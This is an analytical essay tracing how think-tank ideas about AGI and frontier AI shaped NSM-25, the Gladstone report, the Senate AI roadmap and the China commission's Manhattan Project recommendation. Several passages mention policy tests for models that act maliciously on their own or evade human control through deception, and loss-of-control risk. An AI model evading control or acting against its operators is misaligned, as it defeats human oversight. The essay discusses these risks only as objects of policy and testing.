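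The drivers are all inputs, which anyone can check without settling an argument about intelligence. Experts disagree about the step from inputs to capabilities, and the drafters use "may" for that step. "More powerful" and "more general-purpose" are comparatives, so they don't commit anyone to a specific endpoint. An official who expected AGI in 2027 and one who expected progress to slow that year could both have approved the sentence. That was presumably useful in a document addressed to 26 officials, but an agency can't tell from the sentence how fast to move.

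The next day, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary by its staff, Caleb Withers wrote that the same trends could produce models trained with at least 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4 by 2030. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so training compute would have to grow nearly fourfold each year for seven years. Withers thought it would be "reckless to fail to prepare" for dramatic advances, even in areas where current models had disappointed.

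Section 1(g) of the memorandum draws a policy consequence from the trend toward more general AI: agencies may replace many specialised tools with shared systems, which requires them to reorganise. The memorandum later applies the preparedness framing to general capabilities. It gives the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, 180 days to develop or recommend ways of measuring AI capabilities in "general reasoning", science, mathematics and coding.

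The memorandum's list of drivers likely derives from *The AI Triad*, a paper Buchanan published at CSET in August 2020. The paper explained modern AI to policymakers as a combination of algorithms, data and computing power, and the memorandum lists the same three ingredients plus money. At CSIS, Buchanan referred to the people who wrote the memorandum as "we", so the link between the two documents is very direct. But the list is not distinctive. OpenAI had named the same three factors in 2018, and by 2024 most people who followed AI would have come up with them.

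### Frontier models and what to test them for

The memorandum keeps the 2023 order's term "dual-use foundation model" and adds "frontier AI model", which means "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance" as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. The new definition leaves out danger, which was central when Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI in July 2023, and any threshold of computing power. Because the definition depends only on comparison with other models, a model that qualified in October 2024 stops qualifying when enough better ones appear, even if no official amends the definition.

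A closer precedent for a purely comparative definition comes from industry. Also in July 2023, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The wording differs, but this definition also compares a model with the current best. By then the British government was using a similar definition.

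Under Section 3.3(e), AISI has 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests must assess whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". The last two items are the most relevant to AGI.

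"Autonomously carry out malicious behavior" could mean that a criminal starts a program and leaves it to attack targets unattended, or that the model itself acts against the people running it. The drafters didn't specify which they meant, but other parts of the text support at least part of the second reading. Section 3.3(c) lists "system autonomy" as a risk to test for, and the definition of AI safety covers harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models". Section 7 also adopts the definitions in the 2023 order, including the clause on models that evade human control through deception, so the memorandum covers loss of control more firmly than its own wording suggests.

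The testing and reporting rules of 2023 did not include the item about automation. The item is narrower than the automated-research framing, because the testers look only for models that can produce other dangerous models. That is a proliferation problem, and the memorandum makes no claim about the pace of progress. Both people who believe in rapid self-improvement and people who are only concerned about hacking tools that build more hacking tools would want this test.

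AI companies are the more likely source for both items. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. DeepMind's list matches the memorandum's four tests item for item, except that the government added chemical weapons. None of the four tests covers persuasion, which only OpenAI lists.

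AISI also had a practical reason to follow the companies. The tests depended on "private sector cooperation", and companies share results more readily when they are already collecting them. The day before the memorandum was released, officials told reporters that AISI had already secured voluntary agreements to test new systems before release, and described the memorandum as AISI's "formal charter" (White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024)). None of this shows that any one company was the source. OpenAI and DeepMind published within six months of each other, and outside testing groups were working on the same problems.

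### Model weights and "critical technical artifacts"

Section 3.2 of the memorandum, on theft, says that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI innovations. It introduces the term "critical technical artifacts" (CTAs) for information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, attaining or using a model's capabilities for anyone other than its developer. Under current methods, model weights qualify, as do training data and code in some cases. The memorandum adds that "Future paradigms may rely on different CTAs", so the protection would still apply if people built AI differently.

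The term matters most in the memorandum's provision on foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreign purchases of American companies, must consider "as appropriate" whether a deal would give foreigners access to such artifacts, to training techniques or to algorithmic improvements.

The nearest think-tank text is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 and co-written by Jeff Alstott, the RAND official who had helped with the 2023 order. It describes how attackers could steal weights and sets out levels of security that would stop increasingly capable attackers, up to states. The concern is the same in both documents, but RAND concentrated on weights and the memorandum covers more. Janet Egan of CNAS found it "encouraging" that the government had expanded its focus beyond weights to include other sensitive property such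 as algorithms. The memorandum's clause on foreign investment lists algorithmic improvements alongside the artifacts rather than among them, though the practical effect is similar.

NSM-25 also drew on the government's own 2023 order, including its reporting rule on model weights. RAND probably contributed to that rule, so it may have influenced the memorandum indirectly. But the simplest explanation of the 2024 clause is that officials were extending an existing policy.

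| Clause in NSM-25, October 24, 2024 | Closest earlier text | Framing and grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress comes from algorithms, hardware, investment and data, with "little sign of abating" | CSET, *The AI Triad*, August 2020: algorithms, data and computing power | Preparedness: parallel |
| A frontier model is general-purpose and "near the cutting-edge of performance" | Frontier Model Forum, July 2023: models that exceed the most advanced existing ones at a wide variety of tasks | Preparedness: parallel; companies likelier than think tanks |
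| Tests for models that "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" | OpenAI, December 2023, and Google DeepMind, May 2024: autonomy as a risk category | Loss of control: parallel; companies likelier |
| Tests for models that "automate development and deployment of other models" with dangerous capabilities | Google DeepMind, May 2024: machine-learning research as a risk category | Automated research, in a narrow form: parallel; companies likelier |
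| Protection of "critical technical artifacts", including model weights | Executive Order 14110, October 2023: reports on the protection of weights; RAND, May 2024: how to secure weights against states | Theft: parallel; the 2023 order likelier than RAND |
| Agencies must "make use of AI capabilities" or the country "risks losing ground" | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, March 2021: the "age of deployed AI" | Diffusion, mainly adoption by government: parallel |

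The phrase "critical technical artifacts" is unusual enough to trace, so finding it in an earlier think-tank paper would justify a higher grade for the theft row. For the other rows, better evidence would have to come from someone who drafted the memorandum.

### No date, no finish line, no Manhattan Project

The many dates in the public text are all deadlines for agencies. The longest deadline for a single task is 540 days, and some annual reports are required for at least five years. The text gives no date for any capability, so the arrival framing is absent.

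Only two of the memorandum's agency deadlines, of 30 and 45 days, fell before Biden left office on January 20, 2025. They concerned a working group on buying AI and a committee of chief AI officers. The first tests of frontier models were due on April 22. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that anything due after the inauguration depended on the next administration. When Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, the White House called it a document that "burdened American AI adoption", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026).

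The race framing is harder to rule out because the memorandum refers to competition throughout. It aims to "maintain a lead in foundational capabilities" and avoid "strategic surprise". The phrase "decisive edge" also appears, but in a passage about radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion. The memorandum says that losing ground to competitors would weaken US security, US foreign policy and democratic norms, not that the first to reach some threshold would gain permanent control. This is ordinary strategic competition, so race to AGI also gets the grade "absent".

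Some readers still interpreted the memorandum in terms of a race. *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (Castro 2024) credits the administration with taking seriously the threat of losing "the global AI race", a phrase the memorandum does not use. Sam Howell of CNAS commented that the first country to develop and deploy technologies such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology "will gain the upper hand" in deciding whether they serve democratic values. Her comment is closer to the race framing than the paragraph she was annotating, which is about rights and norms.

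The memorandum also doesn't propose a state-run project. The closest it comes is a Department of Energy pilot to evaluate the efficiency of "federated" AI, which draws on several separate data sources or computers, for training at frontier scale. Otherwise it relies on private companies and aims to help them with visas, electricity, permits and counterintelligence. "This isn't the Manhattan Project", Chilukuri wrote, since several private companies were pushing the frontier and selling mostly to other companies. At CSIS, Buchanan asked "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?" after Allen mentioned that four big firms planned to spend $300 billion on data centres and energy in 2025.

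These absences apply only to the public text. Officials on the press call said that the classified annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". The annex evidently contains orders as well as analysis, because section 6 requires agencies to report on their tasks under it. If the administration wrote anything about a Chinese AGI programme, it probably did so in the annex, which outsiders can't read.

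According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), the memorandum makes collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against American AI companies "a top-tier intelligence priority". But the public section 3.2 contains only an order to review the government's intelligence priorities within 90 days and recommend improvements. The annex may contain a stronger order, or the fact sheet may have overstated the public one.

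### Sullivan's range of forecasts

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University on the day of its release. *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), the prepared text of his speech, does not contain "AGI" either, but it is much more specific than the memorandum about what might be coming. Sullivan said that experts were divided. At one end, some thought that AI capabilities would keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", and that this could happen "well within this decade". If they were right, he said, the country could be close to one of the most significant technological shifts in human history. At the other end, some thought that AI had reached a plateau or soon would, and that applying existing systems was what mattered.

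Sullivan said that his job was to prepare the government for "every scenario along the spectrum", in "2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond", and he didn't take a side. His statement closely follows the preparedness framing and includes dates, which the memorandum lacks.

Sullivan's speech is bolder than section 1(e) about timing, but also more balanced. He treated people who expected a plateau as serious experts with a different forecast. Section 1(e) describes a continuing trend and includes a general disclaimer, but does not mention their view.

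Sullivan also listed the kinds of people who had informed him: scientists, entrepreneurs, heads of AI laboratories, cloud companies, researchers, engineers and civil society advocates. Think-tank staff could fall under "researchers" or "civil society", but he mentioned the groups building the technology first and most specifically. Officials could hear directly from the laboratories, without a think tank's help, that powerful AI might come within the decade.

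He was most urgent about adoption. American companies led the world, he said, but a rival that deployed AI faster in its military and intelligence services could still gain the advantage. He warned that the United States might "lose because we didn't put it on the field". He also previewed a policy on spreading American AI abroad, with export controls on the most advanced chips and wider access to less advanced computing. Both the concern about adoption and the export policy belong to the diffusion framing. Someone who expected a single breakthrough to settle the contest would treat slow procurement as a secondary problem.

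Other officials worded the basic premise slightly differently. The fact sheet refers to advances "at the frontier of AI" that will matter for security and foreign policy "in the near future". Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, wrote that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be vital "in coming years". Of these statements, hers comes closest to describing a race, though it refers to keeping a lead rather than reaching a finish line.

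### How CSET, CNAS and CSIS read it

The institutes wrote about frontier AI too. Neither CSET's reactions, by eight of its staff, nor the guide by Allen and Goldston mentions AGI. Both treat the memorandum as a document about large general-purpose models, government adoption and competition with China, which the memorandum does not name.

Sam Bresnick of CSET saw a "fear of strategic surprise" in the text but complained that it didn't say which military applications the best models would make possible. Frontier models had clear potential in decision-making and logistics, he wrote, but little of it had been proven. The text also left out many uses for smaller models, such as on drones. This is a fair objection to the whole approach. If the case for urgency rests on systems more general than today's, officials can't easily say what those systems will be for, and the drafters didn't want to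 say how general they would become.

His colleague Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks due within a year for which AISI was fully or partly responsible, and warned that it lacked the money and staff for them. Under the memorandum, preparedness depends heavily on AISI, which is to run the tests, write the guidance and report to the president every year. An administration that was privately sure AGI was close would presumably have wanted a larger institute, although only Congress could have provided most of the money.

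CNAS was more enthusiastic about the forecast. Paul Scharre called section 1(e) an "important acknowledgment" of the trend towards larger and more general models, with "enormous geopolitical implications". But he thought the drafters were flattering the United States. Like Sullivan, he worried that the country would not use its lead. He argued that a lead of 18 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories "doesn't amount to much" if the Pentagon is five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI.

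Allen and Goldston read the memorandum partly as an explanation of earlier policy. When the administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, it cited China's military use of AI, especially in relation to weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this didn't fully explain reversing 25 years of trade policy. According to CSIS, the memorandum made public a larger and mostly unstated reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI. If that is right, a belief about where AI was heading had shaped policy two years before officials put it in a strategy document. It would also fit the view that people who arrived from CSET in 2021 brought the idea with them, though chip controls had other supporters and purposes.

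ChinaTalk's late-2025 interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* offers some support. Asked to look back on his time in government, Buchanan began with the "many hypotheses" he had held when he arrived at the White House. According to the podcast's summary, he argues that a lead in computing power "buys the U.S. time, not safety" and disappears without enough energy, enforcement and adoption inside government. Each of those concerns has a counterpart in NSM-25.

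### Buchanan and "the AGI discussion"

Allen raised AGI when he interviewed Buchanan in December 2024. He described the memorandum as "wrestling openly" with what might come of things like AGI, although the text never mentions it. Buchanan replied that, "without getting into the AGI discussion", the shift was towards general-purpose systems, which had tremendous value to national security "even if they're not general intelligence".

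Buchanan clearly knew about the discussion and preferred not to join it in public while he was in office. He also argued that it didn't matter to the memorandum. If general-purpose models are already useful enough to change how agencies buy and use software, the policy makes sense whether or not AGI follows.

Buchanan had left government by March 2025, when he appeared on the New York Times podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025). Klein introduced AGI as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task and said it would arrive in "just a couple of years". Buchanan told him that the Biden team had been "building a foundation for something that was coming", which would not arrive during its time in office and which the next team would have to address. A forum post with nearly the same title, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, reproduces the exchange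 that followed.

Klein asked him why the administration had done so little if the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away. Everything was voluntary, Klein said, and the administration had asked only for safety data. He wondered whether officials were "not thinking creatively enough" or whether it was too early.

Buchanan answered that policymakers need to understand what they are doing before they act. He argued that one could consistently extrapolate the trends, conclude that "this is coming pretty soon", and still lack a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for chip controls, which he considered robustly good and a way to gain time. He also said that institutions such as AISI would help whoever was in charge later.

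This defence of NSM-25 is reasonable if one is uncertain about the date, as Sullivan said he was. It is weaker if one is fairly confident that the date is two or three years away, because tests and institutions take about that long to build. Some commenters under the forum post drew the harsher conclusion, with one arguing that a government which believed the laboratories' forecasts would take immediate and drastic action, so officials who merely set up an institute couldn't have understood what they were told. The same commenter was very sceptical of the forecasts but thought that even a modest chance of superintelligence by 2028 justified stronger action. But mild policy doesn't prove that officials disbelieved the forecasts, because they may have lacked the votes, the legal powers or the nerve to act on them.

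In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but thought Klein had declared it imminent "with too much certainty". Section 1(e) didn't need to answer this kind of criticism because it committed the government only to a trend, not to a forecast of AGI within two or three years.

The interview shows that by March 2025 at least one senior adviser, Buchanan, thought AGI was near and described the administration's work as preparation for it. It is weaker evidence of what the drafters believed the previous October, because Buchanan was speaking after five more months of progress in AI and former officials tend to overstate their foresight. Sullivan's speech is better evidence, since he gave it on the day the memorandum was released. It shows that the possibility of transformative AI within the decade had reached the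 top of the national security staff as one of several forecasts.

The gap between what officials said and what they signed most likely reflects the different purposes of a speech and a memorandum. Sullivan could describe a disagreement among experts to a room of officers and leave it open. The memorandum had to tell the Commerce Department what to do in the next 180 days, and the department could carry out an instruction to test two frontier models under either forecast. The gap is not evidence that the AGI literature had failed to reach officials, or that they removed AGI from a draft, since no public draft contains it.

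## Congressional and commissioned texts that named AGI in 2024

The White House left AGI out of NSM-25, but three advisory texts written for the federal government in 2024 used the term. In a report commissioned by the State Department, contractors recommended tighter control of advanced AI. Senators asked for a definition of AGI in a roadmap for AI legislation, and a congressional commission on China recommended, first on its list, a crash programme to build AGI before China did.

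### The Gladstone report

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department commissioned a study of the security risks from "weaponized and misaligned AI", according to beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Gladstone AI, a company founded by the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, did the study and delivered its report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), on February 26, 2024. In March, Time magazine quoted the report's warning that "advanced AI and AGI" could destabilise global security much as the arrival of nuclear weapons had.

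VentureBeat highlighted two dangers from the Gladstone report, the weaponisation of AI and the loss of control over it. Four months earlier, Executive Order 14110 had included a version of loss of control in a legal definition. The Gladstone report made loss of control a main reason for government action.

Claims Journal (2024) summarises the plan's four stages. The government would begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. It would use the time gained to set up basic oversight and build its own expertise. It would then create a domestic legal regime, enforced by a new regulatory agency, and finally extend that regime to other countries. "Defense in depth" means that several controls overlap, so that the failure of one does less damage. Creating the new regulator would have required an act of Congress, as would the licensing that the 2023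 order left out.

The report drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including staff of the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and contacts inside the leading laboratories. Because it had so many sources, and the laboratories alone could have supplied most of its description of AGI, that description can't be attributed to any one think tank.

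The plan's title page assigns responsibility for the contents to its authors and states that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government, though a reader who saw only the headlines might have taken the plan for department policy. The contract shows that somebody at the department wanted to hear about loss of control in 2022, but not that anyone there agreed with the plan's conclusions.

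Congress did not create the agency. Gladstone AI later published a policy guide for Congress and started a series of briefings. In the company's press release, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credited the team with teaching that department's leaders about advanced AI well before ChatGPT came out. An endorsement in a press release is weak evidence, but if Bunnell is right, a private company was already doing work for one department that people usually associate with think tanks.

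### The Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published its roadmap on May 15, 2024. The senators had held nine forums with more than 150 experts the previous autumn. In the introduction, they mention "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that had brought them together, but they name AGI only in the chapter on national security.

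There the senators acknowledge that the intelligence agencies are monitoring AI developed by adversaries, "including artificial general intelligence (AGI)", and suggest legislation to ensure this monitoring continues. They admit to a "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about general-purpose systems reaching AGI, and note that there is no wide agreement on what AGI is or on the threshold for achieving it. They therefore ask the Senate's committees to define the term with experts' help, to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to base a policy framework on that analysis.

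The request uses the preparedness framing but keeps the word "AGI." It also supports one explanation of why binding texts omit the word, which is that agencies can't comply with a requirement based on a term nobody has defined. The next item on the senators' list is the use of AI to manage space debris, so AGI does not seem to have been a high priority for them.

In a less noticed passage, the senators ask for a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They point to the Energy Department's treatment of "Restricted Data", the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons, as a model. The passage frames AI as something an adversary could steal, and it came six months before the China commission compared AGI with the atomic bomb.

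The senators credit the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for their proposed figure of at least $32 billion a year in congressional spending on non-defence AI, so that borrowing is graded "traced". They credit nobody for the AGI passage. Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari of SCSP attended the first forum, but so did Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Alex Karp of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. Any of them could have raised AGI, so the grade for think tanks is "parallel".

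The roadmap contained no specific legislation (The Washington Times, 2024). Schumer told reporters that if anything was going to be accomplished, "it's going to be done by the committees" (FedScoop). That Congress ended in January 2025 without defining AGI in law. The next Congress came closer to meeting the request when it created a committee on AGI in a defence act.

### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

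Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners singled out as the most important. The first of the ten is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

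The recommendation includes two specific actions for Congress. The first is to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the money to pay for them. Federal programmes often depend on annual appropriations, and a company planning a large data centre wants a longer commitment. The second is to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority grades for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders ahead of all others. Like the reporting rules of 2023, the priority system is based on the Defense Production Act.

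The proposal is less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The wartime government also relied on contractors, but it owned the plants and the bomb. This proposal would give large contracts to companies that would presumably keep their own laboratories. The recommendation fully adopts the race framing but does not address how anyone would keep AGI under control.

The commissioners define AGI as systems that match or exceed people in "all cognitive domains" and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which is closer to a description of superintelligence. A programme manager could not tell from this definition when the programme had succeeded. MeriTalk quoted it with "usurp" in place of "surpass", which was either MeriTalk's misquotation or the commission's own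 error, later corrected.

All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on the whole document, so the vote does not prove that each of them strongly supported this item. They describe the text as current to October 11, 2024, thirteen days before Biden signed NSM-25. They were therefore not responding to the published memorandum, even though their report came out almost four weeks after it.

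### The evidence of a Chinese race

A recommendation to win a race to AGI should include evidence that someone else is trying to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters on the day of publication that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked in the report for evidence for this claim and found none. Lovely wrote in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report's few mentions of AGI are all in the sections that recommend the programme.

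The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's research on AI is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report. The chapter's key findings put the United States ahead of China in AI models, total computing power and cloud services and, together with like-minded countries, in advanced chips. The chapter cites industry insiders who said in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind on generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who in April put the gap at two years. But it also cites analysts who thought by June that two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on some measures.

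All of this concerns the quality of existing models, which does not show whether a country is aiming for AGI. The commissioners come closest to addressing intent when they cite China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its 2024 "AI+" initiative to spread AI through traditional industries. They also quote Robin Li of Baidu, who complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. His complaint suggests that the country was not pooling its resources for a single breakthrough.

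In their letter to Congress, the commissioners mention classified briefings and say that some of what they learned may go into a classified annex. As with NSM-25, such an annex could contain the missing argument and evidence. But Helberg made his claim in public, and he didn't reply when Lovely asked him about it.

Think-tank experts advised the commission, which heard 59 witnesses at six hearings in 2024. The technology chapter draws on a February hearing on emerging technologies. The commissioners cite Ngor Luong, then at CSET, on Chinese research spending, and RAND's Edward Parker on quantum computing. They also cite a paper by Luong and two CSET colleagues, who found that most of China's state-backed investment funds fall short of their goals. None of these citations supports the claim that China was racing to AGI, and the paper on investment funds is slight evidence against it.

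### Who compared AGI with the bomb first

The comparison to the Manhattan Project was years old by then. In 2019 Altman told a New York Times reporter that OpenAI aspired to the scale of the Manhattan Project. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. His proposal, a joint effort to make advanced AI safe, was nearly the opposite of the commission's.

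Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024, is a much better match. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring, thought AGI by 2027 was quite plausible, argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and predicted that the government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He didn't expect the government to nationalise the companies outright. He wrote that the project might work through something like defence contracting, as a joint venture of the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government. The first specific action the commissioners proposed is contracting authority for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so the two proposals are similar in structure as well as in name.

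The dates fit too, since the essay came out four months before the commissioners finished their text. By then it had readers well outside the AI world, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it online. But the commissioners attached no footnote to their recommendation, and wide readership is only weak evidence that the essay influenced them.

The wording could instead have come from Republican policy debates. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an executive order on AI that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. Anyone who followed those debates that summer could have picked up the phrase without reading Aschenbrenner. Someone could also have made the comparison independently, because the Manhattan Project is one of the two best-known American examples of a huge, urgent government technology programme.

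Of the five institutes, SCSP used the language most similar to the commission's. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* refers to a race for "more advanced AI, including AGI", and its January 2025 memo on AGI proposed programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Judging by its title, SCSP wrote the memorandum after the November election, when the commissioners had already finished. The published dates make it more likely that SCSP followed the commission than the reverse, unless SCSP had made the same case to the commissioners privately.

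The commissioners themselves remain the best-supported source. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI was "the place where I make the argument" that the United States must be the first mover. Helberg defended the idea to Reuters on similar grounds, saying that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. He was then also a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, so a company interest is conceivable. Neither that possible motive nor the two men's remarks establish who wrote the words "Manhattan Project".

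The recommendation is graded "parallel" as a possible borrowing from Aschenbrenner or any think tank. Aschenbrenner's essay is the strongest candidate among the outside sources, and a statement from one commissioner could raise the grade. The DX rating would be a better lead than another reference to the atomic bomb, because few people outside defence procurement have heard of it. An earlier paper that requested a DX rating for AI would be hard to dismiss as coincidence.

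### Objections, replies and the programme's fate

Besides noting the missing evidence, Lovely found references to a "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a sentence that describes OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These mistakes are embarrassing in a report on technology, but they have no bearing on what China is doing.

Lovely's point about the 2017 plan is stronger. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the Chinese AI industry by 2030. Lovely converts this to about $190 billion and compares it with a commercial forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese market that year. At the exchange rate in the commission's report, a trillion yuan is about $138 billion, so the target falls below the forecast. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would presumably have expected it to be worth more than that. But the plan predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders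 believed afterward.

Lovely compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. In fact, the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The Manhattan Project itself is a similar case, since fear of a German bomb drove it at the start and Allied investigators later found that the Germans had been far from building one.

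Other critics worried more about how China would respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes rivals will not respond while the United States builds a decisive weapon. They expected China to anticipate such a project and sabotage it or escalate. Schmidt chaired SCSP, which had proposed programmes on that model two months earlier, so think tanks had no single position on the idea.

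This objection holds even if Helberg was right about China. If China is racing, an American crash programme raises the stakes for both sides, and if it isn't, the programme could persuade it to start. An advocate can answer that China will pursue AGI whatever Washington does, so restraint only gives up the lead. Settling this requires knowing what Chinese leaders intend, and the public report is weakest on that subject.

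Kuiken's reply, in February 2025, was mostly about the benefits of going first. He told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". Asked what the project would involve, he said that it had to run on contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He also brought up the space race and the Apollo programme. Apollo is a gentler comparison, because it was civilian and public and losing the race to the moon did not leave a country at the winner's mercy. But the comparison also weakens the case for urgency, because the country could tolerate coming second in AGI if the consequences were similar.

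Congress did not establish the programme, but the White House used the comparison again in its Genesis Mission order of November 2025.

The commission's staff have since described China's strategy in quite different terms. Luong, who had moved from CSET to the commission by March 2026, published a staff paper on Chinese AI that month. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but explains that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" means broadly capable AI and does not equate it with human intelligence. In her account, which fits the diffusion framing, Chinese policy aims at goals such as higher productivity in manufacturing, and China expects to win through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than a single breakthrough model.

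Luong's spending figures support the same conclusion. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though she notes another estimate of $98 billion for China. The largest American training run in her comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computing power as the largest Chinese one. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to American chip controls, so the spending gap does not prove that Chinese leaders have no interest in AGI.

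The paper is staff research, and the commissioners have not voted on it. Unlike the 2024 recommendation, it documents a source for its language. Luong cites a July 2022 CSET paper for the meaning of the Chinese term, so that borrowing is "traced". CSET published that paper more than two years before the commissioners called for a race.

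## What think tanks asked of the Trump White House in early 2025

In November 2024 a congressional commission put AGI at the top of its recommendations. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, called for an AI action plan within 180 days. On February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain.

The government accepted replies to its request for input on the Action Plan until March 15. NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 of them on its web page *Comments Received in Response to*, after removing duplicates and replies that didn't address the request. NITRD (2025) dated the release April 24 and promised to consider the same replies when updating the national plan for AI research, so a proposal left out of the Action Plan could still be included in the research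 plan.

OSTP asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and how to avoid imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on private companies. This wording must have shaped the answers. An institute that worried about losing control of AI had to present that worry as a contribution to dominance, or risk seeming to have misread the question.

IFP and OpenAI both said in their replies that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution". A drafter could have copied a paragraph from either reply into the Action Plan without citing it, so any language that entered the plan this way is hard to grade as "traced".

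### Three attempts to sort the replies

Five days after the release, IFP put a searchable database of the replies online. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) explains that its staff used AI to extract the recommendations. The staff attributed 9,313 replies, about 93 percent, to individuals. More than nine in ten of those were very short and negative, with no real policy idea, and about 95 percent concerned copyright.

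IFP found 4,784 recommendations in 721 replies from organisations, including 1,129 on infrastructure, 721 on security, 605 on evidence of AI's risks and 194 on export controls. The number of replies and the number of security recommendations are both given as 721, which may be a coincidence or an error. A recommendation could fall under several topics, so the topic counts overlap. Think tanks concentrated on security and export controls more than other organisations did. Under evidence of risks, some organisations wanted government responses "triggered by different future states of evidence", which is close to a definition of the preparedness framing.

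IFP was hardly neutral in its count, since it had filed a reply itself and described in detail only topics that overlap with its own work. It also gave no error rate for the AI's reading.

In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the replies by outlook. They read 45 closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to label the full set by kind of sender and by up to two of six "worldviews", among them "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk". The model discarded 485 replies as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The other 9,583 included 16 from big technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", a category that covers every private individual as well as think tanks, universities and banks.

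Before the full run, the researchers compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of institution about 99 percent of the time and on the worldview about 85 percent of the time. Both models could still be wrong when they agreed, and the researchers refined their instructions after the comparison.

The labels are also too coarse for a study of AGI. Gemini was instructed to treat any emphasis on American leadership in international competition, or any talk of a global AI race, as hawkish, so a reply about selling chips to allies would get the same label as one about reaching AGI before China. The 45 close readings include none of the five Washington institutes. The researchers did find that industry barely argued for safety, with Anthropic as the notable exception.

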